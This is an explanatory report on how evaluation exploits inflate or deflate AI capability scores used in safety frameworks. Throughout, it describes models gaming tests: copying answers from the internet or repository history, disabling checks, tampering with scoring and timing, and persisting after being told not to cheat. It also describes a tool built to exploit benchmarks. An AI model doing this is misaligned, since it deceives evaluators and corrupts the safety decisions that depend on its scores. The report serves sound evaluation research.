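# How environment exploits distort AI capability scores and dangerous-capability thresholds

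## What a capability score measures and how safety frameworks use it

Companies that build large AI models, along with several outside bodies, test what the models can do before and after release. Some of these tests measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out AI research without human help. Companies use the results in their safety frameworks, which set out how capable a model may become before the company must add safeguards or stop. But a model sometimes passes a test without doing the work, for example by finding the answer on the internet or altering the program that marks the test. The score is then an inaccurate measure of what the model can do, and a company that relies on it may choose the wrong safeguards.

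Most of the public evidence comes from three evaluators and from AI developers. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is an independent research organisation. The other two evaluators are government bodies: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The most relevant developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

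### The parts of an agent evaluation

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, describe an agent evaluation as one in which a model uses tools over many turns to solve a complex problem, such as debugging software or finding a security flaw. Each task consists of a written instruction, an environment (typically an isolated computer with some files and programs) and a success criterion. The harness is the software that sets up the task, runs the model on it and records the result. Part of the harness, called the scaffold, gives the model its prompts and tools, executes the commands it writes and returns the output so the model can choose its next step. A language model on its own only produces text, so what it can do depends partly on the scaffold.

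A run is one attempt by a model at one task. The transcript is the log of that run, with the instructions, the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. A grader, which may be a few lines of code or another model, marks each run as passed or failed, and the pass rate is the share of runs that passed.

Many cybersecurity evaluations use capture-the-flag tasks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tasks in which the model has to find a "flag", a sequence of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated environment, for example by reverse-engineering compiled code or attacking a vulnerable program. Each of these tasks has a defined scope and a set of rules.

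Consider an invented example that is simpler than most real tasks. The prompt gives the model the address of a web server that holds a file containing the flag, and permits it to attack only that server. The harness starts two isolated machines, one for the server and one with a command line for the model. The model finds a login form on the server that passes whatever a visitor types straight into a database query. It enters a fragment of database code instead of a password, gets in as the administrator, opens the file and submits the flag. The grader confirms that the submission matches the stored flag, and the harness records a pass. If the model had used up its token limit (a cap on the amount of text it may process) first, the harness would have recorded a failure. If the evaluators repeat the task six times and the model submits the right flag in four runs, its pass rate is 4/6, or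 about 67%.

The grader in this example checks one string and has no information about where it came from. A model that copied the flag from an online walkthrough would pass just as one that broke into the server would, and only the transcript would show the difference. The problem is worse for agents than for models that only answer questions because, as NIST points out, an agent that can write and run code can act on its environment in many ways, including some the task's designer never thought of.

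### Task length as a measure of ability

A pass rate also depends on how hard the tasks are, so a model that scores 67% on an easy set may be less capable than one that scores 20% on a hard set. METR accounts for this by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a skilled human takes to complete it. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

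A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works alone. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

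The suite behind these figures contains over a hundred software tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To time the tasks, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because a contractor has much less context on a task than someone who does such work every day.

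For each new model, METR chooses and adjusts a scaffold using a small development set of tasks. It then does six independent runs of every task in a larger test set, or about a thousand runs in all. Each run has a token and time limit. Human reviewers check the runs that look like exploits before METR computes the horizon.

The measure becomes less reliable at the top of its range. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. In this range, the result can also depend heavily on how evaluators treat exploits. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR calculated about 11 hours under one scoring rule and more than 270 hours under another, using the same runs.

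### What evaluators mean by cheating

An exploit is an action that gets a passing grade by using a flaw in the environment or breaking the task's rules. Evaluators also call it cheating or reward hacking. "Reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model receives a numerical reward for good results and may find ways to get it that its trainers did not intend. An exploited run is one that the grader passes because of an exploit, and a failed try is an attempted exploit that gains the model nothing.

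The three evaluators define cheating in somewhat different words:

- CAISI (December 2025) looks at the gap between what a task should measure and how its designers implemented it. A model cheats, in the wording of Hamin and Edelman, when it exploits this gap, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement".
- METR (June 2026) counts behaviour by which a model improves its performance through bugs in the environment or through strategies that the task disallows, when it should have solved the task within the expected constraints. The definition is METR's own for its task suite.
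- AISI (July 2026) counts any action that is out of scope for the task, or that the rules explicitly forbid, if the model takes it to reach a goal by a shortcut, a workaround or some other unintended solution.

CAISI further divides cheating by mechanism. Solution contamination means solving a task with information the model was not meant to have, such as a published walkthrough. Grader gaming means satisfying the automatic grader without doing the intended task, such as by disabling the checks in a program so its tests pass.

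All three definitions compare the model's conduct with what the evaluator wanted to test, but they can lead to different verdicts on the same run. Suppose the instructions for a bug-repair task don't mention newer releases of the software, and the model installs one in which the maintainers have already fixed the bug. CAISI found runs like this in its own logs and classes them as cheating. To reach the same verdict under AISI's definition, an evaluator would have to argue that the installation was out of scope. Under METR's, the evaluator would have to argue that access to the newer release was a bug in the environment or that the task disallowed its use. Both arguments seem good, but two careful reviewers might disagree.

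Published cheating rates also differ because AISI and CAISI count different things. AISI reports how often models attempt to cheat, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The figures CAISI published in December 2025 cover only runs in which cheating produced a successful solution. A high rate from AISI and a low one from CAISI may therefore be consistent.

No definition here requires deceptive intent. AISI applies the label "without necessarily implying deceptive intent" and allows that some models may have genuinely misunderstood what the rules permitted. METR's wording concerns behaviour only. NIST goes furthest and declines to ask whether a model understood, or should have understood, that its solution was unwelcome; for the validity of a measurement, it argues, what counts is the evaluator's intent. This seems right as far as scores are concerned. A pass that rests on an innocent misreading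 of the rules is as poor a guide to ability as one that rests on a deliberate trick. (Whether a model knowingly breaks rules is an important question about its safety, but a separate one.)

### Capability thresholds in three frameworks

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares companies' frameworks and finds such thresholds in most of them. The three leading developers' frameworks differ in structure, and even more in how closely they tie thresholds to test results.

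OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys such a model. A model at Critical creates a kind of threat that has no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well.

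Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems that could carry out sabotage on their own initiative in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and, separately, its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following unilaterally.

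Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) uses Critical Capability Levels. Each level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. Google DeepMind has also added Tracked Capability Levels for lesser but still significant risks. The wording on cyberattacks and AI research, the two areas where agent evaluations matter most, compares as follows.

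| Framework and level | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline |
| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, finds unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems and builds working attacks on them; or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Fully automated AI research: a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
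| Anthropic | No separate threshold | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost; or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Levels | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates; or can fully automate any Google team that works on AI capabilities, at similar cost |

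No test measures any of this directly. A suite of capture-the-flag tasks is a proxy for "many hardened critical systems", and someone has to judge how good a proxy it is.

OpenAI gives test scores the most formal role. It sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated evaluations in advance, and a model that reaches one may have High or Critical capability. Staff report the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as expert red-teaming or a third-party evaluation. It judges the evidence as a whole and may consider how robust the evaluation methods are. The group would consider any evidence that the model had exploited the tests at this stage.

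Anthropic says it cannot yet give specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It promises a Risk Report every three to six months that must document its evaluations, their results and other relevant evidence, and discuss whether Anthropic believes its models have crossed a threshold.

Google DeepMind's approach lies between these. It runs "early warning evaluations" and sets "alert thresholds" that a model should cross before it reaches a critical level. These thresholds may draw on test results, expert assessments and other sources. Crossing one leads to a closer assessment of the model. If the model is still far from the critical level, Google DeepMind may raise the alert threshold instead of adding safeguards.

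OpenAI's text, dated April 2025, is the oldest of the three and the most likely to change. Its statement that OpenAI has no model at Critical is out of date, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) placed the Astra model at that level for cybersecurity, still under the existing framework. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model advances from one stage of development to the next, and new "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use.

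### Showing that an ability is present or absent

Evaluators can use a score to show that a model has an ability or that it lacks one, and these are very different tasks. One genuine success may be enough to show that a model can break into a certain kind of server. Five failures alongside it would show that the model is unreliable, but not that it lacks the ability. The evaluator's main task in this case is to verify that the success was genuine.

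Six failures out of six show only that the model failed with this scaffold, these prompts and this token limit. An attacker with better tools or a larger budget might do better with the same model. A claim that a model lacks a capability therefore needs an estimate of the most the model can do. Evaluators call the work of bringing out that best performance elicitation. OpenAI tests with its highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, but still regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Google DeepMind also accepts that evaluations must be conservative, because others may put far more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than its own testers did. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect anyone to try significantly harder than it does.

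The same error can thus be harmless in one use and serious in the other. Suppose that a model looks up some of its flags on the internet and its score comes out too high. Anyone who cites the score as proof of hacking skill is making an unfounded claim. But if the aim is to show that the model falls short of a threshold, and the inflated score is still below it, the conclusion stands and is if anything stronger. (Inflation does have a cost here when it pushes the score over the line, since the developer may then add safeguards or delay a release for no good reason.)

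If a score is too low, perhaps because the model spent its runs on shortcuts that led nowhere, it can still show that the model has a dangerous capability, as long as a few legitimate passes remain. But an evaluator who uses the score to show that the capability is absent may declare a dangerous model safe.

Routine decisions under the frameworks depend heavily on finding that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind considers a model acceptable for further development and deployment if its assessment indicates that the model has reached none of the defined capability levels. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action when the automated evaluations stay below their indicative thresholds. Anthropic expects that the argument against sabotage by its models may at first rely heavily on what the models cannot do.

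Such claims have become harder to defend. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. In August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It concluded that Astra had the capability only after more than three further weeks of evidence.

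The evaluators' definitions of cheating grew mainly out of a concern that it inflates scores. CAISI is concerned with models that score higher without any gain in skill, METR's definition refers to improved performance, and AISI reviews transcripts by hand to make sure that cheating has not inflated its published estimates. These checks help support claims that a model has an ability, but a developer who wants to claim that its model lacks one also has to find out whether exploits, or the measures against them, have hidden something the model can do.

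## How exploits make a score too high

An exploit raises a score only when the model would otherwise have failed the run. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 runs, but 20 of those passes come from exploits. If it would have passed 8 of those 20 runs without an exploit, its honest success rate (the share of runs it would pass if no exploit were available) is 48%, so its score of 60% is 12 points too high. In general, if *e* is the share of all runs that pass because of an exploit, and *q* is the share of those that the model would have passed without one, the score is too high by *e* × (1 − *q*).

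An audit of transcripts can estimate *e*. Nobody observes *q*, because the model never made the honest attempt. In this example the audit alone would show only that the honest rate lies somewhere between 40% and 60%. (This treats the other 80 runs as unaffected, although a model can also lose passes by wasting effort on exploits that fail.)

### Answers the model was not meant to have

CAISI reviewed the logs of its own evaluations to find out how often models had passed by using published answers. A language-model tool flagged suspicious runs, and staff checked each successful case by hand. Cybench is a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past hacking competitions, whose participants often post their solutions afterwards. GPT-5 passed three times by finding a flag or walkthrough online, and OpenAI's earlier model o3 did so once. CAISI found no such passes by the other models it checked.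 If GPT-5 had attempted each challenge once, the three passes would have added 7.5 percentage points to its score. CAISI gave some models several attempts, so the true effect may have been smaller.

In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to repair real bugs in open-source software that the maintainers have since fixed, and tests check the result. CAISI had left internet access on so that models could install the software they needed. In two of its 498 runs, o3 read a newer version of the code online and used what it found to pass. This raised its score by at most 0.4 percentage points.

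A model can also find an answer without going online. A code repository keeps a record of past changes, and if the people who build a benchmark copy a repository without trimming its history, the later fix may still be in the copy. CAISI saw Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 look at such later changes, though never at the official fix for the bug it was working on. CAISI had also left a Cybench flag in a configuration file by accident, and models found it. (All this is separate from training contamination, where a model has already seen the test material before the evaluation starts.)

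Leaked history has had much larger effects elsewhere. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the repository's history. Counting those answers as failures would lower the score to about 61%. If the model had been unable to copy fixes, its score would presumably have been between the two.

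A broader audit by Scale AI, a company that builds AI benchmarks, found the same weakness. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks and found that exploits clustered around a few recurring openings, especially reference solutions in the history. The paper also cites an audit of 731 Claude Opus 4.8 runs by Cursor, which makes coding software. By Cursor's count, the model looked up the fix in the project's public code in 57% of runs and searched the local history in 9%.

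### Satisfying the grader without doing the task

The second kind of exploit targets the grader rather than the answer. In CVE-Bench, a model has to attack a server through a particular publicly catalogued vulnerability (a CVE), but the grader checks only whether the attack had a specified effect, such as making the server unresponsive. In CAISI's internal 15-task version, several models caused the required effect without using the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for instance, was supposed to send a specially crafted request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a pass. Claude Opus 4, o1, o3 and o4-mini also bypassed the intended vulnerability on some tasks, and several models discovered the same loopholes. GPT-4o was among the oldest models in the logs, so this kind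 of exploit does not seem to require much ability.

On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found five tasks that OpenAI's o4-mini passed with code that clearly would not fix the bug. In one, the bug report described a check that failed under certain conditions and suggested how to fix the cause, but the model disabled the check instead. These five passes, out of 498 tasks, raised o4-mini's score by about one percentage point. CAISI found no such passes by GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528, but it warns that its tool may have missed some.

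An exploit can inflate a score more when the grader returns a number instead of a pass or fail. Several tasks in METR's RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, are scored this way. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes a run in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found the correct answer, which the scoring code had already computed, and returned that. It also tampered with the timing so that it appeared to finish almost instantly. A false pass adds at most one pass to the total, but a false speed record has no such limit and could dominate an average.

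METR's figures from that evaluation are for a pre-release version of o3 and are now mainly of historical interest. METR found exploits in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, its broader suite of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually attempted an exploit in every run. METR suggests that the difference arose because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may also have given o3 the idea of bypassing it. But RE-Bench tasks are also harder and use a different scaffold, and METR did not separate the effects of these differences.

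These rates include failed exploits, so they are higher than the share of runs in which an exploit raised the score. METR also excludes from its published capability results any successful exploits it catches. The 30% rate therefore indicates how vulnerable RE-Bench scores would have been to exploits without auditing, but it is little evidence of errors in the scores METR reported.

A faulty grader can inflate a score even when the model exploits nothing. Luo and colleagues count a pass as a violation only if the transcript shows a concrete way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and a link to the grade. They put unearned passes that don't meet this standard in a separate category. In one such pass, a model claimed to have verified a fact on a web page that had returned only an introductory fragment, and the grader accepted the answer. An evaluator who removed every confirmed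 exploit would still leave passes like this in the score.

### Leaks that come from the scaffold

In all these cases the model found the opening during its run. The people who build a scaffold can also put the answer within its reach. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, has a public leaderboard to which companies submit results from their own scaffolds. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes several submissions that its team removed or corrected:

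- OpenBlock's OB-1 contained encrypted solutions inside the agent program. The team removed it from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock has apologised publicly. An earlier OB-1 submission had changed the time limits, which OpenBlock says it did not know was against the rules.
- QuantFlow's Pilot uploaded each task's test files as part of its setup. QuantFlow called this an accident of moving its testing code into the submission. The team removed the entry but invited the company to resubmit.
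- ForgeCode's agent begins each run by writing itself a file of instructions. In several runs it fetched the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The team changed the score of those runs to zero.

Terminal-Bench uses "cheating" more narrowly than the government evaluators do, applying it only to changes by the submitter and calling exploits by the model "reward hacking". Cheating by the submitter removes the whole entry, while an exploit by the model removes only the run in which it occurs. Both inflate the score. If a scaffold supplies the test files, the model may pass every task without doing anything a reviewer would call an exploit. A review of only the model's messages and tool calls could miss this, so the reviewer would have to inspect the setup as well.

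ForgeCode's case falls between cheating and reward hacking. The scaffold made the model write an instructions file, and the model chose to fill it with a solution from the internet. Terminal-Bench listed it as cheating but applied the penalty it reserves for reward hacking.

### How far exploits alone can go

Wang and colleagues built a tool, BenchJack, that tries to score as highly as possible on a benchmark without doing any of the tasks. It wraps an existing coding agent and works in three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and grades a submission, especially where the evaluator handles material that a model can influence. It then searches for eight known classes of flaw. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it and improves it. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and may use only information and actions available to a model during a real evaluation.

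The team applied BenchJack to ten widely used benchmarks, each with 17 to 5,030 tasks. BenchJack produced working exploits for all ten and near-perfect scores on nine, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are so varied that the exploit worked on only one part of it.

BenchJack listed 219 distinct flaws, but a few that affected every task at once caused most of the damage. In one of the two that stood out, the model and the evaluator share an environment, so the model's changes can affect its own grading. In the other, the evaluator accepts results from a location the model could write to. Many of the remaining flaws affect a single task and hardly change the overall rate.

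One round of patches stopped almost all of the original exploits. But when the team ran BenchJack again on the patched benchmarks, it found new exploits, and the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair brought that share below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them. The team concluded that the design of other benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, would have to change.

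A model can thus score close to 100% without any ability at the intended tasks. But BenchJack was explicitly told to avoid the work, and it had a catalogue of flaws and time to refine its exploits, whereas a model in an ordinary evaluation is told to do the task. The share of tasks that BenchJack can exploit is therefore a ceiling on the share that a model will exploit in an ordinary evaluation, rather than a prediction of it.

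### How often models do it, and what they gain

Audits of ordinary runs have found widely different amounts of cheating. Poolside, which develops coding models, reports in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that all four agentic benchmarks it used could be exploited through leaked code history or web searches for the solutions. It removed the leaked history before running its models, then checked the runs with a language-model judge and by hand, and found no significant cheating. This makes Poolside's scores more credible, but it doesn't show how the same models would have behaved if the leaked history had been available.

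The most thorough of these audits covers *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that its designers protected against exploits from the start. The final grading happens offline, in a separate environment, on cases the model never sees. While building the benchmark, the team also tested each task's defences by telling agents to maximise their scores without doing the work. In the main evaluation, 14 models attempted each of 26 long engineering tasks eight times. Language models then read all 2,912 runs, and reviewers checked every counted exploit by hand.

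They found an attempted exploit in 38 runs, or 1.3%, and classed ten of these as the least clear-cut kind. Attempts to tamper with the grader never raised a score, and attempts to recover hidden answers failed. Only eight of the 38 runs earned any reward, and some of those rewards became zero when the team converted them to its published scale. In six of the eight, the program returned stored copies of public example parts, although the task was to build a general converter from drawings. Setting all eight to zero lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points.

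Luo and colleagues found very different results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. They compared models from the same developer on tasks that all of them had passed, and counted a task as exploited if any passing run contained a confirmed violation. The later models passed fewer of these tasks, so their totals are smaller.

| Model | Passed tasks in the comparison | Tasks with a confirmed exploit | Share |
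|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |

The 73% and OWE-Bench's 1.3% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of passed tasks and the second is a share of all runs, and an exploit would not have helped in most of those runs. But the gap is too large for this difference in counting alone to explain. SWE-bench Pro contained ready-made solutions that some models could reach, while OWE-Bench offered little beyond public material from before its release. Whether an answer is available seems to matter at least as much as which model is tested.

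It may also explain some of the sharp falls in the table. Across all five benchmarks, violations that used the code history dropped from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to one for GPT-6 Astra, and from 33 for Fable 5 to seven for Fable 5.1. Luo and colleagues do not attribute these drops to better model behaviour, because they did not standardise access to the code history or the internet between evaluations.

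The 73% of Fable 5's passes that involved an exploit may include some it would have earned without one. Its successor, Fable 5.1, gives a rough idea of *q*, the share of exploited passes that would have been passes anyway. Fable 5.1 passed 24 of the 36 tasks on which Fable 5 used an exploit, and failed the other 12. At most four of those 24 passes involved a confirmed exploit. If the two models were equally able to solve tasks without exploits, then 12 to 16 of Fable 5's 49 passes, or roughly a quarter to a third, would have been failures without the exploit. That is still a large error, but less than half of 73%. This estimate of the error is probably low, since Fable 5.1 is newer and may be able to solve tasks that Fable 5 could not.

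### Why rankings shift as well as levels

Exploits can change how models rank, because some models use exploits more readily than others. In the example at the start of this section, the model with a 60% pass rate and a 48% honest success rate would rank above a competitor that passed 55% of its runs without any exploits.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measured this readiness in eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a model has to complete a set of written tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The model can report the problem or invent an answer that it knows will satisfy a loose automatic check. The researchers deliberately made many of the exploits easy so that weaker models could carry them out too. xAI's Grok 4 exploited the settings most often, and the two Claude models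 in the comparison, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, did so least often.

Training accounts for part of the difference. The team compared four pairs of openly available models. The second model in each pair had received additional reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and it exploited the settings 32% to 170% more often than the first, depending on the pair. The average increase was larger in the coding settings (301%) than in the others (43%), perhaps because developers use so many coding tasks in this training. Some of the increase may be due to greater ability, because several of the original models struggled to get far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit anything.

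Models also exploited the settings somewhat more often when they had more room to reason, although the effect was weak and varied between settings. Developers deliberately test for dangerous capabilities with a model's strongest configuration to see what it can do, but that configuration may also produce more false passes.

A low exploit rate in one set of tests does not guarantee a low rate in another. Claude models exploited least in these eight settings, yet the later Fable 5 had the highest rate on SWE-bench Pro. In CAISI's logs, GPT-5 found the most flags online but had no confirmed successful exploit on SWE-bench Verified, where o4-mini had five. An evaluator therefore cannot measure a model's exploit rate once and subtract the same correction from all its scores, because the size of the error depends on which exploits each benchmark leaves open to that model.

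The same unevenness distorts comparisons over time. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 70 tasks that GPT-5.1 had passed without a confirmed exploit, while the reverse happened on one task. Any difference between their raw scores would reflect this greater use of exploits as well as any gain in skill. When a later model stops using exploits, its progress can look smaller than it is. Fable 5.1 failed 13 of the 49 tasks in Fable 5's comparison, and Fable 5 had used an exploit on 12 of those 13.

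Exploits on OWE-Bench were too rare and too poorly rewarded to change the models' ranking. But the ranking did change when Cole and colleagues scored the models' work on the example cases that came with 21 of the tasks. On average, models scored about 18 points higher on these visible cases than on the hidden ones. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 35 points higher, enough to lift it from eighth place to fifth. The team does not count overfitting to the examples as an exploit in itself, and Argon mostly broke no rules. If a benchmark had graded on the visible cases, an audit for cheating would therefore have left most of the error in its scores.

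## How exploits, and the measures against them, make a score too low

Exploits can also leave a model with a lower score than it would have earned honestly. The model may waste a run on a shortcut that fails, or take one that works and lose the pass when an evaluator discovers it. Evaluators can lower scores further when they repair a test, if the repair removes something the model would have used legitimately. And some tasks are simply broken, so even a capable model fails them. (A model may also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging, but that is a separate problem.)

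### Effort spent on exploits that fail

CAISI found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. Some strategies never worked. On Cybench, all 14 models in this part of the review tried to guess the flag on at least one task, using words from the challenge or other clues, and some did so in most of their attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited the tests at least once, for example to change the expected output or skip a failing test. The harness restored the original tests before grading, so the edits did not raise their scores. OpenAI's o3 also tried unsuccessfully to make the tests load a newer version of the software.

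Some cybersecurity tasks give the model a copy of the target's source code to study. On CVE-Bench, seven models edited this copy to remove protections or make it easier to attack, and o1 and o4-mini did so most often. CAISI presumes they were trying to change the program on the remote server, but editing the copy could not affect it.

A wrong guess does little harm to a model's run, but an edited copy could mislead the model for the rest of it. Suppose a model removes a password check from its copy and then develops an attack that works only without that check. The attack will fail on the real server, and by then the model may have used up its token limit. A model may also submit code it would otherwise have kept working on if its edited tests pass.

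CAISI's counts do not show how many of these runs the models would otherwise have passed. A run may also have been going badly before the failed exploit, since a model with no other approach left to try loses nothing by guessing.

AISI's figures give a rough idea of the most that failed exploits could cost. According to The Decoder, AISI detected attempts to cheat in 14.1% of GPT-5.4's runs on cyber tasks, 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, 9.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 7.8% of Claude Mythos Preview's. If every one of GPT-5.4's attempts had turned a certain pass into a failure, its score would be about 14 points too low. The true loss is probably much smaller, because the model would have failed some of those tasks anyway and could still have solved others after the exploit failed. (Since AISI warns that its monitor may miss some attempts, 14 points is not a strict limit.)

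How much a failed exploit lowers a score also depends on the model's token budget. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), METR allowed 32 million tokens per run and found that the model gained only modestly from tokens beyond the first 5 million. With a budget like this, a model could use several million tokens on a failed exploit and still have enough for a legitimate attempt. Under a tight limit, using that many tokens on an exploit could make the run fail.

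### Whether failed exploits explain o3's results on RE-Bench

Some readers of METR's early results for o3 suspected that its RE-Bench score was low because it had spent too many runs on exploits that did not work. On that benchmark, o3 appeared to score below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though METR put o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half and found it more capable overall than other public models.

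This is plausible, because o3 attempted exploits far more often on RE-Bench than on METR's other tasks, and many of the attempts failed. METR first looked for exploits among unusually high scores. It then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found them, and discovered far more. In one task involving programming-contest questions, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking but was unsure whether looking for non-existent answers is cheating.

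However, METR's scoring could have produced the same result. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports, in its summary of METR's evaluation, that successful exploits scored zero. In a task to speed up an operation on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. If those five runs would otherwise have matched the average of the other 19, setting them to zero lowered o3's average on the task by 21%, so successful exploits, like failed ones, would have hurt its score.

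Failed exploits may explain o3's low score on RE-Bench, but this is a conjecture. The benchmark has only a handful of tasks, so the low score could be due to chance. o3 may also just have been worse at this kind of work. Testing the conjecture would require closing the loopholes and running o3 again on the same tasks.

### When a cancelled pass hides an honest one

METR's standard method is to mark an exploited run as a failure. This removes the false pass, but it also treats the model's honest success rate on such runs as zero. A model may use an exploit because it is quicker, even when it could have solved the task properly. Claude Fable 5's successor, for instance, passed two thirds of the SWE-bench Pro tasks on which Fable 5 had used an exploit.

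Discarding the runs avoids this assumption, but it may leave too little evidence. When METR (2026) discarded the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol used exploits, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the model. Sol might have been able to complete all of those tasks without exploits, or none of them.

CAISI's new instructions for CVE-Bench create a simpler form of the same problem. The grader monitors the target server, and the run ends when the specified effect occurs. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* quotes a new rule under which a model fails if it causes the effect without using the intended vulnerability. A model that floods the server with traffic in its first few minutes will therefore fail with most of its budget unused. It can't go back and try the intended attack, and the result doesn't show whether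 it could have carried it out.

Asking o3 for an honest attempt did not reliably produce one when METR tested different prompts on a RE-Bench task about speeding up the training of a language model. METR ran each prompt 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. Even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned or used an exploit in 14 of the 20 runs.

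A small project that BlueDot published after a one-week course sprint in December 2025 had more success on a similar task. o3 exploited the task in all ten runs, and clearer instructions did not help. When the author added a line threatening disqualification for cheating, o3 exploited the task in three of ten runs, and the other seven looked like genuine attempts. The author considered the effect brittle, and ten runs on one task are too few to recommend this wording. But they indicate that a model which exploits a task every time under one prompt may work on it honestly under another, so its score can depend on a single sentence. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

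### Repairs that take away legitimate tools

Preventing an exploit is better than changing the pass to a fail afterwards, because prevention means the model has to attempt the task legitimately. But the fix may also block a tool or method that a skilled person would use.

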